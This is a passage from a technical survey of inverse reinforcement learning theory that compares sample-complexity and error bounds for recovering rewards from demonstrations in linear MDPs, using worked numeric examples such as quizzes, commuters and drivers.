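The third step needs no estimate of the transition probabilities. Each record contains one observed next state, so V̂_{h+1}(s'_i) is the expected future value plus noise that has mean zero for any given state and action. Least squares averages out this noise. In a linear MDP the expected future value is linear in φ, so a linear regression on φ has the correct form.

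The method of Li and colleagues also avoids a bias by fixing V̂_{h+1} before the regression starts. If the action values and the reward were instead chosen together, by minimising the squared difference between Q_h(s,a) and r_h(s,a) + γV_{h+1}(s'), the loss would be biased, as Kang points out. Its expected value contains an extra term, γ² times the variance of V_{h+1}(s'), so minimising it favours action values that give the possible next states similar values. When V̂_{h+1} is fixed, this term is constant and has no effect on ŵ_h.

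### What the bound contains

With probability at least 1 − δ, for all state-action pairs at once,

|r̂_h(s,a) − r_h(s,a)| ≤ √(φᵀ(Λ_h + λI)⁻¹φ) × C[√(λd) + (1+γ) H e^H A d √log(nH/(λδ))].

Here φ means φ(s,a), Λ_h is the data covariance matrix without the penalty, A is the number of actions and C is an unspecified constant. The first factor is the only one that depends on the state and action. If the dataset holds m effective samples in the direction φ, it is about 1/√m. The proof shows where the other terms come from:

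| Term | Source |
|---|---|
| √(λd) | The ridge penalty, which pulls the reward parameters towards zero |
| 1 + γ | Errors in the current action values, plus γ times the errors in the next step's values |
| H | The range of the action values, from 0 to H |
| e^H A | The conversion of errors in choice probabilities into errors in action values |
| d | √d from the logistic regression and √d from the ridge regression |
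| √log(nH/(λδ)) | The requirement that the bound hold at every step with probability 1 − δ |

Randomness in the next state contributes an error of order H√d, with no exponential factor, so the factor e^H comes entirely from the logistic regression. Errors don't compound over the horizon, because the estimate Q̂_h comes directly from the choices at step h, and later steps affect r̂_h only through V̂_{h+1}.

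If we ignore C and the logarithm, then with H = 10, d = 10, five actions and γ = 1, the main term in the brackets is 2 × 10 × 22,026 × 5 × 10, or about 2.2 × 10⁷. Getting the bound below 1 takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ effective samples. A bound of 1 is still uninformative, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a constant guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. Li and colleagues compare their bound with the one for data that include the rewards, where the factor is of order dH. That factor is 100 in this example, so 10,000 samples give the same precision. The e^H factor alone multiplies the required data by e²⁰, or about 4.9 × 10⁸.

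### Why near-certain choices reveal little

The difficulty already appears in a single state with two actions. Let g be the gap between their values. The demonstrator takes the worse action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^g), and after n observations the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). With 1,000 observations:

| Value gap | Expected choices of the worse action | Standard error of the estimated gap |
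|---|---|---|
| 1 | 269 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.05 | The formula no longer applies |

When the gap is 10, 96% of datasets contain no choice of the worse action. For those datasets, a larger estimated gap always makes the data more probable, so maximum likelihood has no finite solution. Li and colleagues keep the estimate finite by restricting action values to the range from 0 to H, but the estimate then equals the limit the analyst chose. A different estimator wouldn't help, because a demonstrator with a gap of 12 would produce the same 1,000 identical choices 99% of the time.

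The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the gap relative to the noise in the demonstrator's choices. If the demonstrator were five times as noisy, a gap of 10 would produce the same choice probabilities as a gap of 2 does here, and 1,000 observations would give a standard error of about 0.5. A noisier demonstrator therefore reveals more about the size of a large gap, provided that the analyst knows the noise level.

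### How much of the exponential factor is necessary

Li and colleagues leave open whether the factor can be improved. For many problems it clearly can, because e^H allows for a gap of H between the values of two actions in the same state. When rewards are at most 1, a demonstrator with γ = 0.5 expects a discounted total of at most 2, so the gap is at most 2 and e², about 7.4, could replace 22,026. With γ = 1, the gaps can still be small if mistakes are easy to correct. For example, a missed turn delays a driver by a few minutes, however long the trip. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* assumes a limit, separate from the horizon, on the gap between the best and worst actions in any state.

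The proof also loses something when the gap really is large. It bounds the error of every estimated choice probability by roughly 1/√n and then divides by the smallest possible probability, about e^−H, to get an error in the action value. But small probabilities have smaller errors. With a gap of 5 and 1,000 observations, the worse action has a probability of 0.0067 and a standard error of 0.0026, and dividing one by the other gives the correct 0.39. Using 1/√1000 = 0.032 as the error gives 4.7, which is 12 times too large. In general this step costs a factor of e^(g/2). Without it, the factor at H = 10 would be at most about e⁵ = 148 in the two-action example, and offsetting it would take 22,000 times the data instead of 4.9 × 10⁸ times. (The workshop version of the paper by Li and colleagues has e^H where the later revision has e^2H in the bound on the squared error of the action values,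 which would amount to this saving. Its reward theorem still has e^H.)

The remaining factor of e^(g/2) depends on which action has its value set to zero. The model restricts Q to the range from 0 to H and sets Q(s,a₀) = 0, so a₀ is the worst action in every state. The demonstrator therefore chooses it least often, which makes it a badly estimated baseline for every other action value. In the example with a gap of 5, the good action appears in 993 of 1,000 records, so the first factor of the bound is 0.03 at that action. The error of its estimated value is 0.39, so the bound holds only with an extra factor of 12.

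Now suppose the good action is a₀. The uncertain value is then that of the bad action, which appears in only 7 records, so the first factor there is 0.39 and already matches the error. The gap is no easier to estimate than before, but the data-weighted norm now reflects all of the difficulty, so this example needs no exponential factor.

### Setting one action's value to zero

For the linear model, Li and colleagues impose Q(s,a₀) = 0 by assuming that φ(s,a₀) = 0 in every state, and they keep this assumption in the latest revision, from July 2023. No linear MDP with a transition can satisfy this assumption, because the linear formula would then give a₀ zero probability of leading to any state. In algebraic terms, every such MDP has a vector w such that φ(s,a)·w = 1 for all states and actions, but φ(s,a₀) = 0 implies φ(s,a₀)·w = 0.

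The reward theorem still holds because its proof requires linear rewards and action values but not linear transitions. However, it covers only a narrow class of problems. If a₀ has an immediate reward and an action value of zero, its expected future value must also be zero (unless γ = 0). Quitting the quiz meets this condition, but going straight ahead at a junction doesn't. The separate guarantee for the learned policy assumes that expected next-step values are always linear in φ, which the constant function 1 contradicts at a₀. One fix is to require linearity only for value functions that equal zero once the episode has ended, with a₀ as the action that ends it.

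If the problem has no such action, an analyst can keep the original features and omit a₀. Several parameter vectors then fit the choices equally well, and a small penalty on length selects the shortest. Apart from sampling error, the fitted action values differ from the true ones by a function c_h(s) that is linear in the features. The third step still fits a linear function, and the method returns r_h(s,a) + c_h(s) − γE[c_{h+1}(s')], a shaped version of the true reward.

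Setting Q(s,a₀) to zero when it isn't zero also shapes the reward, with c_h(s) = −Q_h(s,a₀). Li and colleagues remark that the assumption does not affect their analysis. But they measure the learned policy by its undiscounted total reward, and for that purpose the shaping is harmless only if γ = 1. Adding it up over an episode, a policy's expected total changes by the expected value of

c_1(s_1) + (1 − γ) Σ_{h=2}^{H} c_h(s_h).

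If γ = 1, only the first term remains, as with ordinary shaping. If γ < 1, a policy loses (1 − γ)Q_h(s_h,a₀) for each later state it visits, so the recovered reward penalizes visiting states where even a₀ has a high value.

In another version of the quiz, the player can leave after round one with a prize of 0.7 or go on to a final round that always pays 1 and offers no choice. Without discounting, going on is better by 0.3. A player with γ = 0.5 values leaving at 0.7 and going on at 0.5, and so leaves 55% of the time. The method sets the value of the final round's only action to zero, so leaving is better by 0.2 under the recovered rewards. An agent that maximises the undiscounted total of the recovered rewards will therefore leave and lose 0.3, even though the analyst used the correct γ and had unlimited data.

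Van der Laan and colleagues state the general result that all rewards fitting the behaviour give the same difference in value between two policies if the analyst evaluates both with the demonstrator's discount factor and transition probabilities. If the analyst changes either one, the difference generally depends on which reward is used.

### Average error instead of error everywhere

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* obtains a bound with no exponential factor by measuring error differently. The data are a single long recording of N steps in an infinite-horizon, discounted problem. The method estimates the policy by maximum likelihood and takes the logarithm of the fitted probabilities. This logarithm is a reward that would produce the fitted policy. From all the shaped versions of this reward, the method selects the one with the smallest mean square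 over the state-action pairs the demonstrator visits.

With γ = 0, this centres the reward in each state. If the demonstrator picks one action 80% of the time and another 20%, the log-probabilities are −0.22 and −1.61, and the selected rewards are 0.28 and −1.11. These rewards average to zero when weighted by how often the demonstrator takes each action. For larger γ, the selection is still an orthogonal projection onto a subspace, so the error in the reward is no larger than the error in the estimated log-probabilities.

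The *Statistical analysis* bound applies to the mean squared reward error over the demonstrator's state-action pairs. If the candidate policies include the true one, the bound shrinks like 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. Let α be the smallest probability that any candidate policy gives to an action. The bound grows no faster than the cube of log(1/α). With two actions whose values differ by 10, log(1/α) is about 10 and its cube is about 1,000, whereas squaring the e^H of Li and colleagues gives 4.9 × 10⁸ at H = 10.

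The two results are compatible because an average over the data gives little weight to actions the demonstrator rarely takes. In the two-action example with 1,000 observations, the root-mean-square error of the estimated log-probabilities over the data is 0.03 whether the gap is 1 or 5. The error at the rare action is much larger when the gap is 5, but that action makes up less than 1% of the records. An analyst can rely on the average error when describing what the demonstrator usually does, but a small average is little evidence that the reward is accurate for actions the demonstrator avoided.

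The paper also bounds the mean squared error when the action values are assumed only to be smooth functions of a state with m continuous coordinates. The bound is a multiple of N^(−2b/(m+2b)), where b is larger for smoother functions. A lower bound with the same exponent shows that no estimator can improve on this rate, even when the analyst knows which shaped version to recover. With b = 2, halving the typical error takes 16 times the data for four coordinates and 4,096 times the data for 20. With a correct linear model and known features, it takes four times the data in either case.

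The selection step also requires the transition probabilities, which the analyst rarely knows. The paper approximates them with a finite set of basis functions, and its bound multiplies the approximation error by 2γ/(1 − γ). This factor is 18 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99, so the approximation must be much better when demonstrators look far ahead. In a linear MDP, the expected next-step values are exactly linear in φ, so this source of error disappears.

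### Confidence intervals for particular quantities

Van der Laan and colleagues observe that an analyst often wants a particular number, such as how much better one policy is than another, and may not need the true reward to get it. They prove that the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy can replace the reward when comparing policies under the demonstrator's discount factor and dynamics. In the first quiz, using log-probabilities as rewards gives an expected total of −0.81 for always continuing and −1.39 for quitting at once, a difference of 0.57 before rounding. The rewards recovered with Kang's soft value give the same difference, with 0.15 + 0.42 = 0.57 for continuing and 0 for quitting.

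When the analyst needs a specific reward function, van der Laan and colleagues fix its average in each state under a chosen reference policy, which generalises the use of an anchor action. An anchor fixes only an action's immediate reward and leaves its future value free, so it assumes much less than Q(s,a₀) = 0. For example, a customer who buys nothing today may reasonably get zero reward today but still expect to enjoy tomorrow's purchases.

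Their estimator first plugs a fitted policy and fitted transitions into the formula for the quantity of interest. It then adds a correction, which is an average of weighted differences between the observed data and the fitted models' predictions. The correction removes the leading part of the error, leaving terms that depend on squares and products of the fitted models' errors. If each fitted model is off by 0.1, the remaining error is of order 0.01. The analyst can therefore use flexible machine-learning models for the policy and the transitions and still get a confidence interval whose width shrinks like 1/√n. The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

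The same approach gives confidence intervals for the coefficients of a linear reward. The paper defines these as the coefficients of the best linear approximation to the normalised reward, so they have a clear meaning even if the reward isn't linear in φ. Unlike the bound of Li and colleagues, these guarantees hold only in the limit of large samples, so an analyst can't use them to work out how many demonstrations are enough.

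They also require every action to have a probability above some positive minimum. That rules out actions the demonstrator never takes but allows rare ones, which still cause problems. For γ = 0, the correction for a normalised reward includes the reference policy's probability of each action divided by the demonstrator's. With a gap of 5, anchoring on the worse action makes this ratio 149, while anchoring on the better one keeps it close to 1. An analyst who can choose the anchor should therefore pick an action the demonstrator takes often.

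## Estimating the reward from demonstrations by matching feature counts

Li and colleagues estimate the reward one step at a time, without predicting where an action leads. An older approach compares whole trajectories, which requires a model or simulator of the dynamics. Its error bounds contain no factor of e^H, but they depend instead on the curvature of a loss function, and that curvature can be exponentially small when the demonstrator rarely makes mistakes.

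### Matching performance without knowing the reward

Suppose that the reward is φ(s,a)·θ, with the same θ at every step. Adding up the feature vectors along a trajectory gives its feature counts. The expected feature counts of a policy π are the average of these totals over the trajectories it produces:

φ(π) = E[φ(s_1,a_1) + ... + φ(s_H,a_H)].

A policy π has expected total reward θ·φ(π), so two policies with the same expected feature counts have the same expected reward whatever θ is. Suppose a courier pays 2 tolls and arrives 6 minutes late on an average day, and a learner takes different roads but has the same averages. If each toll lowers the reward by 1 and each minute late lowers it by 0.5, both score −5. If the weights are instead 3 per toll and 0.1 per minute, both score −6.6.

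In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use this fact to imitate a demonstrator whose reward they don't know. Their algorithm picks a reward under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by as much as possible, then computes an optimal policy for that reward. It repeats these steps until no reward gives the demonstrator more than a small advantage. Some mixture of the policies found then nearly matches the demonstrator's feature counts. Abbeel and Ng show that the algorithm needs few iterations and that the mixture performs almost as well as the demonstrator under the true reward, even though the algorithm may never find that reward.

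The number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the number of states, because the analyst estimates only d averages. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, gives an explicit bound. Suppose that θ and the feature counts of every trajectory have length at most 1, so that total reward lies between −1 and 1. With 1,000 demonstrations and exact knowledge of the dynamics, the policy that best matches the average counts then falls short of the demonstrator by at most 0.20, with 95% probability.

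This performance guarantee implies little about the reward. If all rewards are zero, every policy is optimal, so θ = 0 is consistent with any demonstrated behaviour. And if a courier takes the toll road on half of all days, this behaviour is optimal in the ordinary sense only under rewards that make the roads equally good, and those rewards would fit any other split too.

### A convex loss

An entropy bonus removes this problem, because each θ then has exactly one soft-optimal policy, π_θ. Following Kang, give the bonus a weight of 1, and let

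J*(θ) = max over π of [θ·φ(π) + entropy of π],

where the entropy of a policy is the expected sum of the entropies of its action choices. Let φ̂ be the average feature counts of the n demonstrations. Min-max inverse reinforcement learning picks the θ that minimises

L̂(θ) = J*(θ) − θ·φ̂.

The name comes from the maximum over policies inside a minimum over rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the same problem underlies two widely used methods, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and generative adversarial imitation learning.

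For any fixed policy, the expression in brackets is affine in θ. The maximum of affine functions is convex, and subtracting the linear term θ·φ̂ keeps it convex, so every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum.

The gradient has a simple form too. Changing θ slightly also changes the soft-optimal policy, but that policy was already the best one, so to first order the change in policy has no effect on J*. Only the direct effect of θ remains, which is φ(π_θ). The gradient of the loss is therefore

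φ(π_θ) − φ̂,

the learner's expected feature counts minus the demonstrator's average counts. Gradient descent raises the weight of any feature that the learner collects too rarely and lowers the weight of any feature it collects too often. At a minimum where no limit on θ is binding, the counts match exactly.

Suppose each demonstration is a single choice between an action with feature 1 and an action with feature 0, and the demonstrator picks the first 80% of the time. The loss is log(1 + e^θ) − 0.8θ. At θ = 0 the learner picks each action half the time, so the gradient is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and θ should rise. The minimum is at θ = log 4, or about 1.4, which matches the value difference implied by the choice probabilities. If the demonstrator had always picked the first action, the loss would keep falling as θ grew, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the length of θ.

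### Why luck separates feature matching from maximum likelihood

Another way to estimate θ is maximum likelihood under the soft-optimal policy. To compare this with feature matching, take the formula log π_h = r_h + E[V_{h+1}] − V_h and add it up along a trajectory. The result is

−Σ log π_h(a_h|s_h) = J*(θ) − (total reward of the trajectory) + luck.

Luck is the value of the state that occurred minus its expected value, summed over the starting state and each later transition. The left side is the maximum-likelihood loss for one trajectory, and the right side without luck is the min-max loss. Luck averages to zero under any policy, so the two losses are equal with unlimited data. They are also equal in every finite sample if the starting state is fixed and the transitions are deterministic, because luck is then always zero.

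When transitions are random, the average feature counts in the demonstrations may not match the expected counts of any policy. Suppose a commuter takes the train on 5 mornings out of 10 and walks on the rest. Trains arrive early half the time, but 4 of the 5 the commuter took were early. With one feature for taking the train and another for arriving early, the average counts are (0.5, 0.4). A policy that takes the train with probability p has expected counts (p, p/2), which cannot equal (0.5, 0.4) for any p. Maximum likelihood uses only the commuter's choices, so it gives equal estimates for the values of taking the train and walking.

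Feature matching goes wrong here because the loss can fall without limit. Raising the weight of being early by 2 and lowering the weight of trains by 1 doesn't change any policy's expected reward, but each time this change is made, the reward of these lucky demonstrations rises by 0.3 and the loss falls by 0.3. This direction is in the kernel of the Hessian, so *Fast Rates* removes it by projecting θ onto the identifiable directions. After this projection, the learner takes the train 56% of the time instead of 50%. More demonstrations shrink the discrepancy, because the proportion of early trains approaches one half.

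Maximum likelihood avoids this error, but its loss can be hard to minimise. At each step, the loss subtracts the expected soft value of the next state. The next step's term cancels this value if transitions are deterministic, but if they are random, part of it remains for states that the demonstrator could have reached but didn't. Soft values are convex in θ, so subtracting them can make the loss non-convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step problem with a single demonstrated trajectory in which two rewards have losses of 1.29 and 1.48, while the reward halfway between them has a loss of 1.64. An algorithm that improves the fit in small steps may therefore stop at a poor solution.

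### The error bound

The main theorem of *Fast Rates* measures parameter error with M, the Hessian of J* at the true θ. As before, M is the sum over steps of the expected value of A Aᵀ, where A is the chosen action's advantage over the average action in each feature. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of M, which must be positive, and let B be the largest possible length of a trajectory's feature counts. If n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

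(θ̂ − θ)ᵀM(θ̂ − θ) ≤ C [d* log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²)].

The square root of the left side is the error in the Hessian norm. This norm is like the data-weighted norm, except that M measures the information in one average demonstration instead of in the whole dataset. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learner's shrinks at the same rate. If the demonstrator isn't soft-optimal, the theorem still holds, but θ is then the weights whose soft-optimal policy comes closest to the demonstrator's behaviour, and the divergence bound includes the remaining distance between that policy and the behaviour.

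The effective dimension d* equals the trace of ΣM⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the demonstrator's feature counts across trajectories. When the demonstrator is soft-optimal, transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, all the variation in the counts comes from the demonstrator's choices, so Σ = M and d* = d. Random transitions or a random starting state add variation to Σ but not to M, which makes d* larger.

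The increase can be large. Suppose a commuter chooses between two roads, one of which has an extra traffic light that is always red. Both roads also pass 99 lights that are each red half the time, and the only feature is the number of red lights. If the commuter doesn't mind red lights, the choice of road contributes 1/4 to the variance of that number and the other lights contribute 99/4, so d* is 100 even though d is 1. After 1,000 trips, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.63 with feature matching and 0.06 with maximum likelihood, which uses only how often the commuter picks the road with the extra light.

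### Where the rate comes from

If φ_E denotes the demonstrator's true expected counts, the loss computed from the sample equals the loss with unlimited data minus θ·(φ̂ − φ_E). This term is linear in θ, so sampling error changes the loss's gradient but not its curvature.

If the loss were exactly quadratic, a tilt of Δ = φ̂ − φ_E would move its minimum by M⁻¹Δ. The squared Hessian norm of this shift is ΔᵀM⁻¹Δ, and its expected value is tr(ΣM⁻¹)/n = d*/n. To turn this expected value into a high-probability bound, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a vector version of Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded random vectors deviates from its mean.

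The actual loss is not quadratic, so its curvature at the estimate may differ from its curvature at the true θ. Its second derivatives are averages of products of two trajectory totals of A, and its third derivatives are averages of products of three. If no trajectory total is longer than B_A, each third derivative is at most B_A times the corresponding second derivative, a property called pseudo-self-concordance. Moving θ by a distance r then changes the curvature in any direction by at most a factor of e^(B_A r). Within a distance of 1/B_A, this factor is at most e, which affects only the constant C.

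Earlier analyses of inverse reinforcement learning bounded the excess loss (the loss at the estimate minus the smallest possible loss) by a quantity of order 1/√n that also grew with the square of the horizon. The 1/√n rate follows because the sample loss is within about 1/√n of the true loss at every θ. The new proof also uses the estimate's distance from the minimum, which is only about 1/√n. The excess loss is at most this distance times the tilt, which is also about 1/√n, so the bound is about 1/n.

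This is a real improvement rather than a change of units, because both rates describe the same excess loss. Near the minimum, excess loss is roughly proportional to the squared parameter error, so the older rate would imply a parameter error of order n^(−1/4) instead of 1/√n. At n = 10,000, these errors are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

### How much data the theorem needs

With d* = 10 and n = 1,000, the leading term d*/n is 0.01, so the error in the Hessian norm is about 0.1. If the smallest curvature λ is 0.01, an error of length 1 in the flattest direction has a Hessian norm of only √0.01 = 0.1, so the Euclidean error can be about 1. It is typically that large if all ten directions are this flat. If only one is, the typical error in that direction is about 0.3.

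Even the figure of 0.1 is only what the large-sample formula predicts, because the theorem doesn't yet apply at n = 1,000. The proof requires

n ≥ 8 B_A log(2/δ) × max{B_A d*/(c²λ), B/(cλ)}, with c = 1 − 1/e.

With deterministic transitions we can take B_A = 2B. If B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the requirement is about 295,000 demonstrations. The number is this large partly because the estimate has to be close enough to the true θ for the curvature to be nearly constant, which here means a Hessian-norm error below 0.05. By the large-sample formula, 4,000 demonstrations would be enough for that. The remaining factor of 74 comes from the constants and from requiring 95% confidence. With random transitions we generally take B_A = 2HB, so the requirement also grows with the square of the horizon.

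*Fast Rates* also gives a version of the theorem without a minimum sample size, but it multiplies the error by a factor that depends on the maximum length allowed for θ. If that maximum is 1 and the other numbers are the same, the bound on the Hessian-norm error at n = 1,000 is about 1.8, which is almost useless because the error can't exceed 2. The performance guarantee for feature matching with the same 1,000 demonstrations was much smaller, at 0.20, because it doesn't depend on curvature. An analyst can therefore have good evidence that a policy will perform well but almost no guarantee about the reward.

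No other estimator can achieve a better rate when transitions are deterministic. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for any θ₀ and any estimator, some true θ arbitrarily close to θ₀ gives a squared Hessian-norm error of at least a constant times d/n, with probability at least one half, once n is large. The proof uses at least 8^d candidate values of θ, so close together that their trajectories are too similar to reliably identify the true θ from n demonstrations. The constant is about 0.00015, so for d = 10 and n = 1,000 the error before squaring would be above 0.0012. This is far below the predicted 0.1, so the upper and lower bounds have the same rate but differ greatly in size.

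When transitions are random, even the rates of the upper and lower bounds can differ, because the upper bound contains d* and the lower bound contains d. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood could close this gap, because its effective dimension is d when the demonstrator is soft-optimal. But its loss may be non-convex, and nobody knows whether any method is both statistically optimal and practical to compute, even when the states can all be listed in a table.

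### Near-deterministic demonstrators

If the demonstrator almost always takes the same action in a state, A is almost always close to zero there, and the state adds little to M. With one state and two actions whose features are 1 and 0, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the worse action. The table shows the sample-size requirement for this case, with δ = 0.05 and B = B_A = 1.

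| Value gap | Curvature | Minimum number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 380 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 1.6 million |

At the minimum in the last two rows, we expect the demonstrator to have taken the worse action about 74 times. The exponential factor from choice-based estimation therefore reappears as 1/λ. It doesn't show in the main term of the bound, which looks equally good in all three rows, because the Hessian norm gives little weight to flat directions.

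When several steps share the same θ, a demonstrator's hesitation between actions at any step helps the analyst estimate θ. A driver who is torn between a toll road and a slow road reveals how they trade off tolls against time, and the analyst can use those weights in states where the driver never hesitates. But if the driver never runs a red light, the data give only a rough lower limit on how much they dislike doing so.

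### What linear transitions add

The fast rate assumes linear rewards but not linear transitions. In a gridworld with a million squares and five possible moves, linear transitions require at least 200,000 features by Lee and Oh's bound. But the reward may depend on only three features, such as mud, hills and reaching the exit, in which case the statistical bound uses d = 3.

The analyst has to know the transition probabilities, because computing the gradient requires finding the soft-optimal policy for the current θ and predicting its feature counts, and both depend on where actions lead. If the analyst estimates the transitions, that estimate adds errors that the theorem doesn't account for.

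Linear transitions make these calculations easier because d numbers are enough to describe the soft action values at each step. A planner can estimate these numbers by regression instead of updating a table with an entry for every state. The reward and the transitions may also use different feature maps. For example, the reward may use three features, which determine the statistical error, while the transitions use a much larger set that only the planner needs.

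*Fast Rates* describes the computation as a game in which one player adjusts the reward and the other adjusts the policy. If both players use suitable online learning algorithms, the average of the reward estimates from K rounds has a loss within about 1/√K of the minimum. Projected gradient descent works for the reward player. For the policy player, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point to Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), who prove the kind of guarantee needed for discounted, infinite-horizon linear MDPs. Their algorithm makes small policy updates in each round, so it doesn't have to solve a full planning problem for every new reward. However, they use the guarantee to bound the quality of the policy without an entropy bonus, not the accuracy of the reward.

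The number of rounds can be large. With d* = 10 and n = 1,000, the expected excess loss due to sampling is about d*/(2n) = 0.005. Reducing the optimisation error to the same level takes about 40,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

In continuous spaces, solving even one planning problem may take a lot of computation. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) avoids repeated planning by writing the optimality conditions as constraints on the unknown reward and enforcing a random sample of them. It assumes an optimal demonstrator instead of a soft-optimal one.

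### When to copy the policy instead

Behavioural cloning skips the reward and fits a policy directly to the recorded actions. It doesn't require the dynamics. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse the version that picks the policy with the highest likelihood. If the demonstrator's policy is one of N candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 log(N/δ)/n.

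The distance between the two policies' trajectory distributions ranges from 0, if the distributions are identical, to 2, if they never overlap. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.034. The bound does not depend directly on the horizon or the curvature, although a longer horizon may require more candidates.

For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, up to a normalising term, behavioural cloning achieves a rate of d/n. Reward learning achieves the same rate with d reward features when the model is correct and transitions are deterministic. The better choice therefore depends on whether the reward or the policy has the simpler description. In a maze with 10,000 squares and five moves, a table of move probabilities has 40,000 free entries, while the reward may have three weights, in which case reward learning needs far fewer demonstrations.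 But if a driver has a simple habit, such as always slowing down near a school, that doesn't maximise any reward built from the chosen features, only behavioural cloning can learn it.

In a linear MDP, reward learning has less of an advantage when rewards and transitions use the same features, because a soft-optimal policy then needs only d parameters per step, or Hd in total. Reward learning that uses the same θ at every step has d parameters, which suggests that it saves at most a factor of H. Luck can cancel this saving by making d* larger than d. If the reward weights differ between steps, reward learning also has Hd parameters.

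Knowing the dynamics has another benefit when actions are continuous. A cloned driving policy may steer slightly wrong, drift towards the edge of the road and reach positions that no demonstration covers, where its errors grow. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie that such errors can grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case for a broad class of methods that ignore the dynamics, including behavioural cloning. In feature matching, the analyst simulates the learner's own trajectories, so drifting off the road changes the learner's feature counts and the optimiser can correct the drift. This protection covers only rewards that are linear in the chosen features. If no feature measures distance from the edge of the road, a policy can match every count and still drive too close to the edge.

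## Testing which rewards fit the demonstrations

Without an entropy bonus, feature matching cannot identify a single reward. An analyst can instead test whether each candidate reward fits the demonstrations, rather than add assumptions until only one remains. Suppose a designer has drafted several reward functions for a delivery robot and has recordings of an expert driver. A reward function fits if the driver's behaviour would be optimal under it, and several may fit. Lazzati and colleagues work out how much data this test needs in a linear MDP, assuming an optimal demonstrator and rewards between −1 and 1.

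### The feasible set

Write J(π, r) for the expected total reward of a policy π under a reward r, and J*(r) for the highest expected total that any policy can reach. If π_E is the demonstrator's policy, the feasible set contains every reward r with

J(π_E, r) = J*(r).

The true reward is always in this set, along with many rewards that potential shaping can't produce from it.

Requiring the reward to be linear in the features reduces the number of rewards that fit the demonstrations, and can rule out too many. Suppose a driver chooses once between a motorway and a back road, and the only feature, with weight θ, is 1 for the motorway and 0 for the back road. The driver takes the motorway in dry weather, which is optimal only if θ ≥ 0, and the back road in snow, which is optimal only if θ ≤ 0. Only θ = 0 fits both choices, and it gives the two roads equal reward. The driver probably does have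 a preference, but the features can't express the effect of snow. With a second feature for taking the motorway in snow, many rewards would fit.

For a single decision, the feasible set collapses to the zero reward if no nonzero weighting makes every chosen action at least as good as its alternatives in the same state. Lazzati and colleagues give a general condition that instead pools actions across states. They conclude that only the zero reward is feasible if no hyperplane separates the feature vectors of the chosen actions from those of the rejected actions at any step. This condition is too weak to guarantee a collapse because it compares actions from different states. Suppose the driver prefers a feature value of 1 to 0 in dry weather and 3 to 2 in snow. Any positive weight explains both choices, but no threshold separates 1 and 3 from 0 and 2.

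In a linear MDP with several steps, the features can express constant rewards before the last step, and these rewards are always feasible. In the worst case, they are the only feasible rewards, and they are no more informative than a reward of zero.

### Why learning the whole set takes so many demonstrations

An analyst can estimate the feasible set from samples of the demonstrator's choices. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the number of samples must grow in proportion to the number of states, S, even if the analyst can ask what the demonstrator would do in any state.

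The proof needs only one decision and one feature. Suppose there are S equally likely road conditions. One driver takes the motorway in all of them, so every θ ≥ 0 is feasible. A second driver takes it in all but one, so only θ = 0 is feasible. The two feasible sets are far apart, and the analyst can't tell which one is right without asking about the exceptional condition. With a million conditions and 100,000 questions, the chance of having asked about it is 10%. Linearity doesn't help, since there is already only one feature.

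Smooth features alone don't help either, because the demonstrator may act differently in two states with similar features. Lazzati and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable if the features of the chosen actions also vary smoothly, because the whole policy can then be inferred from a fine enough grid of states. In a large state space, that grid may be very large.

An analyst sometimes already knows the demonstrator's policy, for example because the demonstrator is a program with readable code. Then only the transitions are unknown, and about H⁵d²/ε² episodes of exploration suffice, ignoring constants and logarithms. Lazzati and colleagues explore with a routine from *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022), which gathers samples in every feature direction without a reward. They then fit the transitions by least squares and keep every reward under which the known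 policy is optimal in the fitted model.

Nobody can run this last step as written, because the set contains infinitely many rewards. An accurate estimate of the set is guaranteed to contain a reward close to the true one, but the analyst can't tell which one it is.

### A score instead of a yes or no

The lower bound depends on a very small difference in behaviour. If θ = 1, the second driver makes a mistake that lowers the reward by 1 in one of the S conditions. When S is a million, the average loss is only a millionth, but the feasible set still excludes θ = 1.

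Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no definition with a score,

C(r) = J*(r) − J(π_E, r),

which is the demonstrator's suboptimality under the candidate reward. They call it (non)compatibility. Feasible rewards score 0, and the worst possible score is 2H. This is the min-max loss from feature matching without its entropy bonus. The difference is in how the analyst uses it: instead of searching for the θ that minimises the loss, the analyst computes it for a given θ and accepts the reward if the score is at most some threshold Δ.

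Their example has a diner who chooses between a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup, and who always eats the muffin.

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Muffin and cake swapped | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Soup best, others equally bad | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup best, cake worst | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |
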